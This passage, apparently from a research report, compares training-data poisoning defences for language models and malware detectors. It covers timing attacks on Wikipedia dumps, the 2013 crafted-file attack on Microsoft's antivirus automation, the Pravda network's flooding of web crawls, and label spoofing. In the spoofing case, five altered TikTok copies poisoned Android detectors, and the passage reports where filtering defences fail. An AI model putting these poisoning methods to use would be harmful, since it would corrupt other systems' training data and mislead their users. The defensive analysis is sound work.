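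The change may still have weakened the attack by accident. The new exports draw on an internal table of the current version of every page, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes as refreshed once a day. An export from a stored table need not follow the old article-by-article schedule. But if the daily refresh runs at a regular hour, an attacker might aim for that hour instead. The 2022 estimates cannot show whether the attack is now weaker, because they depend on how the old programs worked.

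The old system is still running. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page labels the old text dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new exports, but an engineer wrote in the task tracker that there was no plan to remove the old file containing current articles. That file is the most convenient of the old ones for a developer who wants article text without discussion pages or past versions.

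The new exports come with more checks. Each has a list of SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. The design notes on Wikimedia Phabricator also describe a periodic job that looks for edits the pipeline missed or recorded wrongly. Both checks make the copy match the live site more closely, including any vandalism on it.

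### Feeds that carry signs of an edit's reliability

A developer could estimate whether volunteers will undo an edit instead of waiting to see. Wikimedia Enterprise attaches what it calls credibility signals to each article it delivers. They include a model's estimate of how likely the latest change is to be reverted, the edit count and first edit date of the editor who made it, and whether administrators have restricted who may edit the page. Wikimedia Enterprise lists training language models among the signals' uses.

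A developer should not treat the revert estimate as conclusive. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an editor tried to simplify one cell of a summary table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model gave the edit a 72% probability of reversion, although the editor had made 1,632 edits since October 2022. Dropping every edit with such a score would discard some honest work, particularly on busy topics. Wikimedia Enterprise says that a single revision cannot signal much trust, even from the most trusted editor, and that trust grows only over several revisions. This supports combining the score with a waiting period. Some signals are also missing in some languages, and developers would need them most in languages with few moderators.

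Developers do buy the feed. Wikimedia Enterprise has announced partnerships with Mistral AI and Amazon, and it has another with Pleias for training open models. Having access to the signals doesn't mean a company filters training text with them, though, and these companies may want Wikipedia mainly so that their assistants can look things up. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle, since Wikimedia Enterprise now offers structured snapshots to holders of free accounts. It has also published a dataset on Kaggle of English and French articles prepared for machine learning. Olmo 3's developers, who document their whole pipeline, used an ordinary dump.

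### Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle

Malware researchers wait for a file's label to settle, because the content of a stored file never changes. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before taking final verdicts, and they also required a rescan after at least 30 days for files that looked harmless.

The extra condition applies to harmless-looking files because most early mistakes are malicious files that pass as harmless. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) used a sample of about 1% of the programs submitted to VirusTotal, which the team rescanned eight months after collection ended. Among programs with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and 0.25% lost five or more. A clean result on the first day is provisional, unlike a result with many detections, which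 rarely changes much.

Waiting therefore helps when an attacker uploads new malware that no engine recognises, hoping it enters the corpus as goodware. It is unlikely to help much against the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues demonstrated, because an engine that recognises the borrowed malware fragment today will probably recognise it in three months. The 0.25% does not measure how often companies correct false alarms, because most files with many detections are malicious, but a defender has no reason to assume that such corrections are common.

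The files that benefit most from the delay are also the hardest to detect. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the classifier released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of malicious files in the ordinary test set at a 1% false positive rate. It does substantially worse on the 6,315 malicious files that every engine missed at first.

### What waiting costs

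A vendor that waits 90 days trains its detector without the last 90 days of malware. EMBER2024 gives a rough idea of the effect, because its training files come from 52 consecutive weeks and its test files from the next 12. The 94.48% is therefore a score on programs up to 12 weeks newer than anything in training. A vendor would probably score lower, because it also has to judge files whose verdicts remain unclear, which the team discarded.

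The clearest loss is new malware families (groups of related malicious programs). Joyce and colleagues found 75 families that appeared at least ten times in the 12 test weeks and never in training. They accounted for 2,709 files, just under 1% of the malicious test files. The true share is higher because the count leaves out rarer families and files without a family name. Even a small share can matter if one of the new families is spreading fast.

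Vendors can reduce the harm from waiting while still holding files back. They can write signatures for a new threat as soon as analysts identify it, and train the classifier on it later. They could also train immediately on files that many engines flag and hold back only the apparent goodware, since files flagged by many engines are rarely cleared later. However, this would let spoofed labels into the training data sooner.

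Delay harms a language model much less than a malware detector. A model that lacks the last month of Wikipedia edits is slightly out of date, and fine-tuning or a search tool can supply recent facts. Olmo 3 used a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, a much longer gap than any holding period would cause. Holding content also has a larger potential benefit for language models, since a developer can rarely afford to repeat pretraining to remove poison.

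The March 2023 dump still contains any vandalism that was live when the program copied it, however long a developer waits to use it, because nobody applies later corrections to that file. Malware researchers avoid this problem by looking up the verdict again after the wait. A developer could do something similar with the full edit histories that Wikimedia already publishes, by taking the most recent version of each article that editors had left in place for 30 days. This would remove most short-lived vandalism, but the text would be at least 30 days old and the download much larger, and on a quiet page 30 days may pass without anyone reading the change.

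Holding content before using it helps only if someone or something reviews it in the meantime. Volunteers review Wikipedia and about 70 engines scan files on VirusTotal, but most web pages get no comparable review. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has neither a trusted reference copy nor a curator who can detect malicious changes, and that an honest update may alter a page completely. Without a reviewer, a developer who compares successive crawls can tell only that a page changed.

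Olmo 3 keeps the newest of several near-copies. If a site owner deleted a spam comment between two crawls, this rule would keep the clean page, but if a spammer added one, it would keep the spam. So for pretraining, delay takes little effort and is worth using on Wikipedia and other sites with active moderators, but it would do little for the rest of the web text.

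## Judging who supplied the content

Waiting before using a web page gives little protection if nobody reviews the page. A developer can instead check who supplied the page and whether to trust them. Antivirus companies had to do the same for files in 2013, after somebody exploited the way they share samples with one another.

### The 2013 campaign against antivirus companies

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer and a program from Epson. Two Microsoft employees, Jia and Batchelder (2013), reported that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, the abstract of their talk at the Virus Bulletin security conference. Microsoft corrected the mistake within eight hours, then found that somebody had fed its automated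 systems hundreds of doctored files the day before.

Microsoft had automated this work because malware arrived in large volumes and each version circulated only briefly. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides for the talk, describes the process. The company collected files from customers and other security companies. Software analysed each file, combined the result with the file's reputation and other vendors' verdicts, and wrote a signature if it classified the file as malicious.

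The attacker took harmless programs and inserted fragments of the signatures that Microsoft and other vendors use to recognise malware. Between 6 March and 12 April, about 300 of these altered files reached VirusTotal through the anonymity network Tor. Many vendors flagged them and passed them on to other companies. Microsoft's software misclassified them as disguised malware and generated signatures meant to catch them and related files. Some of those signatures relied on code from the original programs, so they also matched the unaltered versions.

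A second batch of about 2,000 files began arriving on 29 April, and more were still coming when the two gave their talk in October. These were junk files, some built so that a signature for the junk would also match an unrelated file. One such signature matched VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing console games on a computer, and Microsoft counted this as a near miss.

Two of the crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Andreas Marx, who investigated for the laboratory, found that vendors give files to aggregators, which pass them on to testers and other vendors. The testers check the files but ultimately trust the vendors. A worthless file can therefore end up in the tests used to judge products, which encourages vendors to detect it.

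Batchelder and Jia did not identify the attacker. They assumed he was looking for weaknesses before a more serious attack, such as making one vendor's product block a chosen company's software. They searched the previous three months for signs of such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

### What Microsoft changed

Some of Microsoft's changes limited the damage a bad file could do. Its software now tries to recognise harmless files that somebody has altered, and it detects them only with a narrow type of signature that does not extend to related files. These signatures had relied on a short checksum, which an attacker could match on purpose, so Microsoft now also requires a matching cryptographic hash. It also began checking for anomalies in the reports that customers' machines send back, because an attacker might be faking those reports.

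The other changes concerned what companies told each other. A vendor that received a file from another vendor saw a reputable sender and could not tell that the file had started as an anonymous upload. Microsoft therefore wanted companies to attest to the source of each sample they shared. Its automation also stopped giving a file "credit" for detections, since other vendors might have copied them. The changes also included a cross-vendor working group, and Microsoft set out to make other companies aware of the problem. The abstract and slides contain no measurements of how well any of this worked.

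### A ransomware family with copies that did not run

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now called ATLAS. A change to MITRE's repository, *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), describes one of its cases, which comes from the security company McAfee. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples to a file-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same creation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a program to produce variants of one real sample. Some variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

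According to the entry, the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine learning models use to identify the family. The evidence for this claim is thin, because the entry credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee but cites no published analysis, names no affected product and measures no change in any detector. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database, repeats the account without adding measurements. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as altering data or labels to plant weaknesses in a model. In the McAfee case, misleading files entered a shared pool and received a malware label, but neither entry documents a resulting weakness.

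### Files that no customer had

Batchelder and Jia describe both batches of crafted files as "never seen in wild", meaning that they had not turned up on real computers. Microsoft could tell because its antivirus software reports what it finds on customers' machines. Malware that criminals use normally appears on somebody's computer, but the crafted files existed only in the channels through which security companies exchange samples.

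McAfee relied on weaker signs of the same kind, such as the burst of uploads and the identical creation times. A variant that could not run was also unlikely to have infected anyone.

A vendor loses little by acting on this signal, because a signature for a file that no customer has protects nobody. New malware is an exception, because a researcher may upload it before it has spread. A file's absence from customers' machines is therefore a better reason to wait than to discard the file.

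An attacker could try to defeat the check by faking reports from customers' machines. Batchelder and Jia list this risk and examined the reports that arrived through Tor. About one machine in 100,000 used Tor, and those machines seemed four times as infected as the rest, but Batchelder and Jia found no sign of fake reports. In a more alarming press account of the talk, reposted by the blog cyberinfocts (2013), Batchelder says that about 10,000 poisoned files a month were arriving through sample sharing and that they made up 0.1% of Microsoft's own customer reports. The slides mention "thousands" of crafted files a month. The 10,000 figure may count the same file each time another vendor shares it.

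### What could show that nobody reads a page

For web pages, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that real people use a site. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a good case for testing possible signals because several organisations have studied it and suspect that it is aimed at machines. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of over 190 sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number at 150 and reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own.

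Traffic is the closest match to Microsoft's signal. The Decoder reports that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that most of its pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. United24 Media, citing the same investigations, reports averages of 955 monthly visitors for one English-language site and 1,006 for another. If the 3.6 million articles were spread evenly over 150 sites, each site would have published about 2,000 a month, or roughly two for every monthly visitor at either of those sites, a ratio at which few honest publishers would keep working.

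Common Crawl's snapshots contain web pages but no data on how many people read them. A company that runs a search engine or a browser can estimate traffic, but most other developers would have to buy estimates, which are unreliable for small sites. Low traffic alone is also weak evidence against a site, because a village newspaper or a specialist's blog may have few readers. A high ratio of output to readers is stronger evidence, although an attacker could avoid it by publishing slowly.

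Links from other sites are easier to obtain, since a crawl already contains them, but they are also easier to plant. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Wikipedia articles cited the Pravda network and that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained the network's content. A developer who trusted every site that Wikipedia cites would have trusted the network's cited sites as well.

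Domain age would count against many of the network's sites, because the network keeps adding new ones (Euromaidan Press, *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*). But it would also count against every honest new site, and a patient attacker can buy an expired domain with years of history. Ownership records could reveal such a purchase, but they also produce false alarms, as Carlini and colleagues found when they searched for past attacks, and registrants can often hide their identity.

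Ownership is more useful for linking sites together than for judging a single site. One site in the Pravda network might pass for a small news aggregator, but 150 sites that share an operator and republish the same sources would be hard to mistake for independent publishers.

### How much Pravda text reached Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) audited Common Crawl and found 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had started giving the domain a higher rating. Even if all 40,000 pages had appeared in a single release of two billion, they would have made up only 0.002% of it, and a developer's filters would then have removed some.

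DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. Its method is to give a model the opening of a known article and check whether it reproduces the rest, which requires a base model, one that has not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

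The model could reproduce some older material from other operations, but not all of it. Common Crawl had archived a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from a different Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. For many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, Common Crawl had stored only empty pages because of how the sites were built. But the model could reproduce a press release that a Chinese state broadcaster had paid to distribute.

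The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, though the text may have come from a copy on another site. It is much weaker evidence of what the model tells ordinary users, who do not begin by typing an article's first sentence. DFRLab writes that the network's presence in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its own failure with Reliable Russian News is a reason for more caution.

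*The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training data, gives a larger count. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associated with the network and found nearly two million documents from 2024 alone. His list of domains probably includes ordinary publications. His counts begin in 2013, about a decade before the network's English site appeared, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which established newspapers have "Pravda" (truth) in their names. He estimates that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

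He also found these domains in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from NVIDIA, where they supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He takes this as a sign that quality filters miss propaganda. But if many of the documents came from ordinary newspapers, a good filter would have produced the same pattern.

### Whether the network has changed chatbots' answers

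The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text that language models will learn from. The group's researchers describe this as the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The best-known evidence of an effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's breakdown, the chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in another 48% of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

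Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four runs of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 cited it to support the false claim.

The questions that produced citations matter more than the totals. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Almost all of the citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network where there is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever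 exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters.

Other evidence is weaker. In an informal test described by UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because propaganda fills gaps in coverage. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule this out but think it unlikely here, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

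None of these tests shows that training on the network's text changed a model. The chatbots could search the web while answering, and Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write of the network "infiltrating the retrieved data". When a chatbot cites a page, it has normally just found that page by searching. To detect an effect of training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search switched off, or compare models trained with and without the pages. Graf and colleagues made such a comparison with small models and their own slanted passages.

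An operator can easily stop a chatbot from citing a bad domain at any time by blocking that domain in search, but cannot delete what the model learned from it in pretraining. There is good evidence that the Pravda network has reached training archives, but evidence that it has altered a model through them is so far lacking.

### Lists of sources to reject or accept

The simplest control is a list of domains that a developer excludes. Most pipelines, including Olmo 3's, already have one for spam and adult content. Bergmanis and colleagues, of the Latvian company Tilde, extended theirs to propaganda when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They blocked domains restricted under EU law, including the Pravda network, as well as domains on public lists and on their own list.

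A developer that relies on legal restrictions does not have to decide alone which outlets are propaganda. Governments make that judgement, and a developer in another country might be less willing to trust them.

After applying the blocklist, Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the documents into 200 topics and deleted those in topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the rule is based on topic rather than author, it would delete an independent reporter's account of the war along with a propagandist's. Bergmanis and colleagues believe they were the first to filter propaganda from a language model's training data in this way.

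*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured what such lists miss. Trained coders marked whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A domain blocklist missed most of the results that did, because such content also appeared on mainstream sites. Judging the supplier by domain fails whenever someone outside the site wrote the content, as with a paid press release, a republished article or a reader's comment.

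Quality filtering does not solve the problem either. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb, a family of cleaned and widely used text datasets, by matching web addresses against a list of outlets. State media publish plenty of accurate news, so these articles are not necessarily poison. But their presence in FineWeb shows that a page's ownership has little to do with whether it passes the filters. The extraction also shows that developers can check a finished dataset for particular suppliers if it keeps its web addresses. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) makes such checks easier by providing domain statistics for 96 snapshots and the addresses used in three training datasets.

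A list of accepted sources protects better than a blocklist because it excludes new propaganda sites by default, but it also excludes every other new site. Rules based on traffic, links or age would have much the same effect, removing new local newspapers, personal sites and the sites of small organisations. This loss may be tolerable in English but could be severe in small languages. After cleaning, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English and only about 10 million of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. A rule that rejects a handful of little-known sites could remove a noticeable part of the Latgalian text.

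### Licensed text and signed records

A developer can also use only text that it has a clear right to use, which usually means knowing where the text came from. The Common Pile is 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. At roughly four bytes a token, it would contain about two trillion tokens, about a third as many tokens as the mix that trained Olmo 3. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at several petabytes, probably over 100 trillion tokens, so the Common Pile would be about 2% of its size.

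A licence allows a developer to use a text but doesn't show that the text is trustworthy. Vandalism on Wikipedia, for example, is covered by the same open licence as the rest of the site. A paid feed from a publisher offers more protection, because the publisher is known, is bound by a contract, has a reputation to lose, and can correct or withdraw an article later. Such feeds favour publishers large enough to negotiate them.

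A publisher or dataset maker can attach evidence of origin to data by digitally signing it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. For pictures and other media, a standard called Content Credentials binds signed information about origin and edits to the file. In 2013, a signature would have shown which company introduced each crafted file, but not whether the company had got it from an anonymous uploader. The sourcing attestation that Microsoft wanted covers this, but it depends on the honesty and care of whoever makes it.

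### The 2025 government guidance

Six agencies set out a scheme for such controls in May 2025: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2025) announced the guidance as best practice for organisations that train and operate AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also publishes the full text, which is advice and not regulation.

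It recommends that organisations use authoritative sources where they can and keep a signed record of where data came from and how it changed. This record should be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite its history. People who revise a dataset should sign their revisions. Buyers of datasets and models should consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free of "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this assurance much weaker, because a supplier who has not looked for poison can truthfully give it.

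These measures suit data that an organisation commissions, buys or produces itself, including most fine-tuning data. The guidance is far less confident about web crawls. It repeats Carlini and colleagues' objection that crawls have neither a trusted curator nor a reference copy. It calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", a criticism that would apply to every blocklist described above. An organisation without the resources to check its data should not use web crawls until some infrastructure for trust exists.

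The guidance suggests relying on consensus instead of trusted domains, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the Pravda network already does and publishes the same material across them. A developer who could not tell who owned each site would count this one operator as 150 agreeing sources. Consensus would also remove anything that appears in only one place, such as original research on a small site, so it would penalise the same publishers as a list of accepted sources would.

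In their guidance, the agencies also ask users to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before ingesting it. CPO Magazine objects that this is not really possible at web scale. The agencies nearly concede this, calling the filtering of foundation model data a "best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe exact methods.

### Which vendor controls have a web counterpart

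| Vendor control | Nearest counterpart for web text | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether customers have the file | A site's traffic compared with its output | Partly: few developers have the data, and honest small sites can look similar |
| Attestation of a sample's source | Signed records and contracts with suppliers | Well for purchased and commissioned data, hardly at all for crawls |
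| No credit for copied detections | Counting separate owners instead of separate sites | In principle, but ownership is hard to establish |
| Watching customer reports for anomalies | Watching for domains that grow suddenly between crawls | Well: the data are public |
| Recognising altered clean files | Comparing a page with a trusted earlier copy | Only for sites such as Wikipedia that keep histories |
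| Stricter signature matching | None | A language model has no signatures to tighten |
| Cross-vendor group | Shared lists of manipulative domains | Partly: researchers and regulators publish lists, which go out of date |

Anomaly monitoring is the easiest of these to adopt. The English Pravda site grew about a thousandfold in Common Crawl within a year, and a developer could have detected this by comparing domain counts across snapshots, without reading any pages. Some legitimate sites also grow quickly, so a person should review the flagged domains, which is feasible if the threshold is high enough to keep the list short. Monitoring would miss a slow campaign or one spread over many domains.

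Source attestation is harder to transfer because the two fields acquire data differently. Somebody submits each file to a vendor, so the vendor can demand information from the sender or give less weight to anonymous uploads. A crawler fetches pages itself, and the site owners have made no claims to anybody. Developers could ask publishers to sign their pages, but until most honest publishers did so, a missing signature would not be a reason to distrust a page.

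Wrongly rejecting content also does different harm in the two settings. Microsoft could ignore a file that no customer had because detecting it would have helped nobody. A web page that nobody reads may still contain facts or phrasing that would benefit a model, and in a small language it may be one of few examples. A cap on how much text each owner can contribute would avoid some of this loss, since it would limit a flood of 3.6 million articles without affecting small sites. It would do little against an attack that needs only a few hundred pages, such as the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

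## Deciding whether to trust other parties' labels

A file or page from a known source can still have the wrong label. Malware researchers still depend on antivirus engines for labels, and developers of image models depend on captions from web pages. In 2013, Microsoft stopped giving files credit for other vendors' detections because one vendor might be copying another. A Russian competitor had already shown how quickly a false verdict could spread.

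### How false verdicts spread between vendors

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky's researchers then repeated the test with more files and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, they created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file.

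The ten files without a fake detection were included for comparison, but the post gives no result for them. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a forum post attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, about a similar test with the magazine. According to that forum post, nobody flagged the untouched files. This is weak evidence, but it is the result that copying would produce.

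Researchers at ESET, a rival company, thought the demonstration overstated the problem. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), they pointed out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one other vendor called the files "suspicious" instead of malicious, and only in its online scanner. The figure of 14 is therefore a maximum, and Kaspersky's researchers also thought some detections came from over-aggressive rules, not copying.

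ESET's researchers also relayed a report that at least two products had flagged a "hello world" program, which only prints a greeting, built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. They wondered whether a vendor had written a general rule from the fake detections. If so, false labels on ten files had caused a false alarm on a program that nobody had labelled, much as a poisoned training set would.

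Kaspersky's researchers blamed product tests for giving vendors a reason to copy each other's detections. The tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the testers could check, so for most files they relied on the reputation of the source and on how many scanners flagged the file. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file could then lose marks for missing malware. The researchers admitted that other scanners' verdicts had influenced some of their own detections too.

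The two companies soon settled their argument in a joint post, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, agreeing that scanning a file with many engines is a useful first step but no substitute for checking what the file does. Boris Sharov, the head of another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a comparable test. It sent a testing laboratory slightly altered harmless files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later half of all products did, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov proposed that each vendor analyse every file itself. That is a lot of work, since ESET's researchers put the number of samples reaching a virus laboratory at tens of thousands a day even in 2010.

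### An allegation of sabotage

Menn (2015), in the Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, made a much more serious claim about Kaspersky Lab. Two anonymous former employees said the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They said its engineers inserted bad code into widely used programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, expecting rivals to flag the originals as well. By their account, Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies he believed were copying his software. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said Microsoft was attractive because smaller vendors followed its lead.

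Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had run one public experiment with 20 useless files and had itself suffered in 2012 from bad files that an unknown person uploaded to VirusTotal.

Reuters later reported emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky wrote of "rubbing out" AVG, but noted that the emails did not confirm an attack. Kaspersky's company replied that they might not be genuine. Reuters also said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the false alarm about printer software that Microsoft suffered in 2013. The former employees described a technique that matches that incident, but Microsoft had explained it publicly two years before they spoke, so the match does little to corroborate their allegation, which still rests on two anonymous sources.

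### Making engines mislabel a harmless app

Engines can also give the same wrong label without copying each other. In the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues demonstrated on Android apps, each engine correctly detects the borrowed malware fragment but wrongly labels the app containing it as malicious. Common detectors do not read the part of the app that holds the fragment, so they are trained on the original app's features paired with the label "malicious".

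The team tested this with three established sets of features, and adding the fragment changed none of them. Drebin records the permissions, system functions and network addresses that an app uses. MaMaDroid summarises the order in which the app calls system functions, and MalScan summarises how the app's functions call one another.

To avoid polluting a shared service, the team uploaded only 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, marked each as research material, and had them deleted afterwards. Engines flagged every app, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, but the upload test's result was 13. The team also submitted 20,284 apps that it had taken apart and reassembled without the fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. So the fragment caused the detections, and 13 is far above the threshold of five that Joyce and colleagues used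 for EMBER2024 or the four that *MH-1M* recommends.

For the training experiments, the team simulated the wrong labels on about 40,000 apps, half of them malware. It trained detectors on 80% of the apps and tested them on the rest, using ten random splits. With 328 spoofed apps, or 1% of the training set, the share of malware detected at a false alarm rate of 0.1% fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the detector. A neural network using Drebin features had the largest drop, from 54.9% to 43.3%. The paper's headline 15% drop is therefore closer to the worst case than to a typical one. Every drop at 1% poison was also smaller than the standard deviation across the ten splits. The damage was clear at 10% poison, where the neural network caught only 6.2% of malware, though a detector built from many small decision trees still caught 76.8%.

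The targeted attack needed far less poisoned data. The team targeted TikTok by adding copies of it to the training set, each with one small change to its features and labelled as malware. Five copies, 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make four of the five detectors flag the real TikTok in every run at a 1% false alarm rate, and the fifth in 80% of runs. The detectors' overall accuracy barely changed.

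At the stricter 0.1% false-alarm rate, the results varied more. Five copies never fooled the decision-tree detector, and it took 500 to fool it every time. Even 1,000 copies did not fool a simpler linear detector. A vendor that tolerates very few false alarms therefore gains some protection but catches less malware. The team tested only one target app, so it is unclear how much easier or harder other apps would be to target.

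### A defence that trusts the neighbours

Lan and colleagues tested a defence called Deep k-NN. For each training example, it finds the examples with the most similar features and compares their labels. If an app is labelled malicious but most of its neighbours are labelled harmless, the app's label is probably wrong, and the defence removes the app.

The table shows the results at a 0.1% false alarm rate, using 11 neighbours and 100 altered copies of TikTok.

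| Detector | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Malware caught without defence, no poison | Malware caught with defence, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 0% | 0% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 80% | 0% | 88.2% | 72.6% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 80% | 51.9% | 57.0% |
| MaMaDroid, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 58.9% | 12.1% |
| MalScan, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 66.8% | 14.3% |

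The defence stopped the attack on three detectors but made all three worse at finding malware. Two became almost useless, even with no poison in their training data. A vendor using the defence would miss more malware all the time, even if no attack ever came. At a 1% false alarm rate, the defence did not stop the attack on any detector, and at best it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90%.

According to the team, the defence failed because the altered copies of TikTok resemble each other and all have the same false label. When the defence compares a copy's label with those of its neighbours, most of the neighbours are other copies supplied by the attacker, so the labels match.

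Lan and colleagues suggest other remedies but did not test them. Detectors could also read the parts of the app where the fragment is hidden. Vendors could keep a list of trusted developers' digital signatures, since altering an app breaks its signature. This would prevent a false alarm on the genuine TikTok even if the detector had learned to flag it, but it would not help an unknown developer. Researchers could also look for apps with nearly identical features and conflicting labels, which would work only if the corpus included both the original app and the spoofed one.

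### When counting verdicts helps

A threshold is still better than believing any single engine. Zhu, Shi and colleagues examined how researchers use VirusTotal, and whether their methods work, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). Of 93 papers that described how they turned verdicts into labels, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those called a file malicious if one engine flagged it. Most papers looked up the verdicts only once.

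The team then collected daily verdicts for 14,423 Windows programs that nobody had submitted before 31 August 2018. About half had at least one detection on the first day. Over 396 days, 65 engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. Around two thirds of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine changed a verdict and then changed it back, usually the next day. Many of the changes followed updates to an engine, but in 15% of cases the same version of an engine gave the same file a different verdict, which the team could not explain.

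The threshold determines how much this instability affects a file's label.

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Files whose label changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

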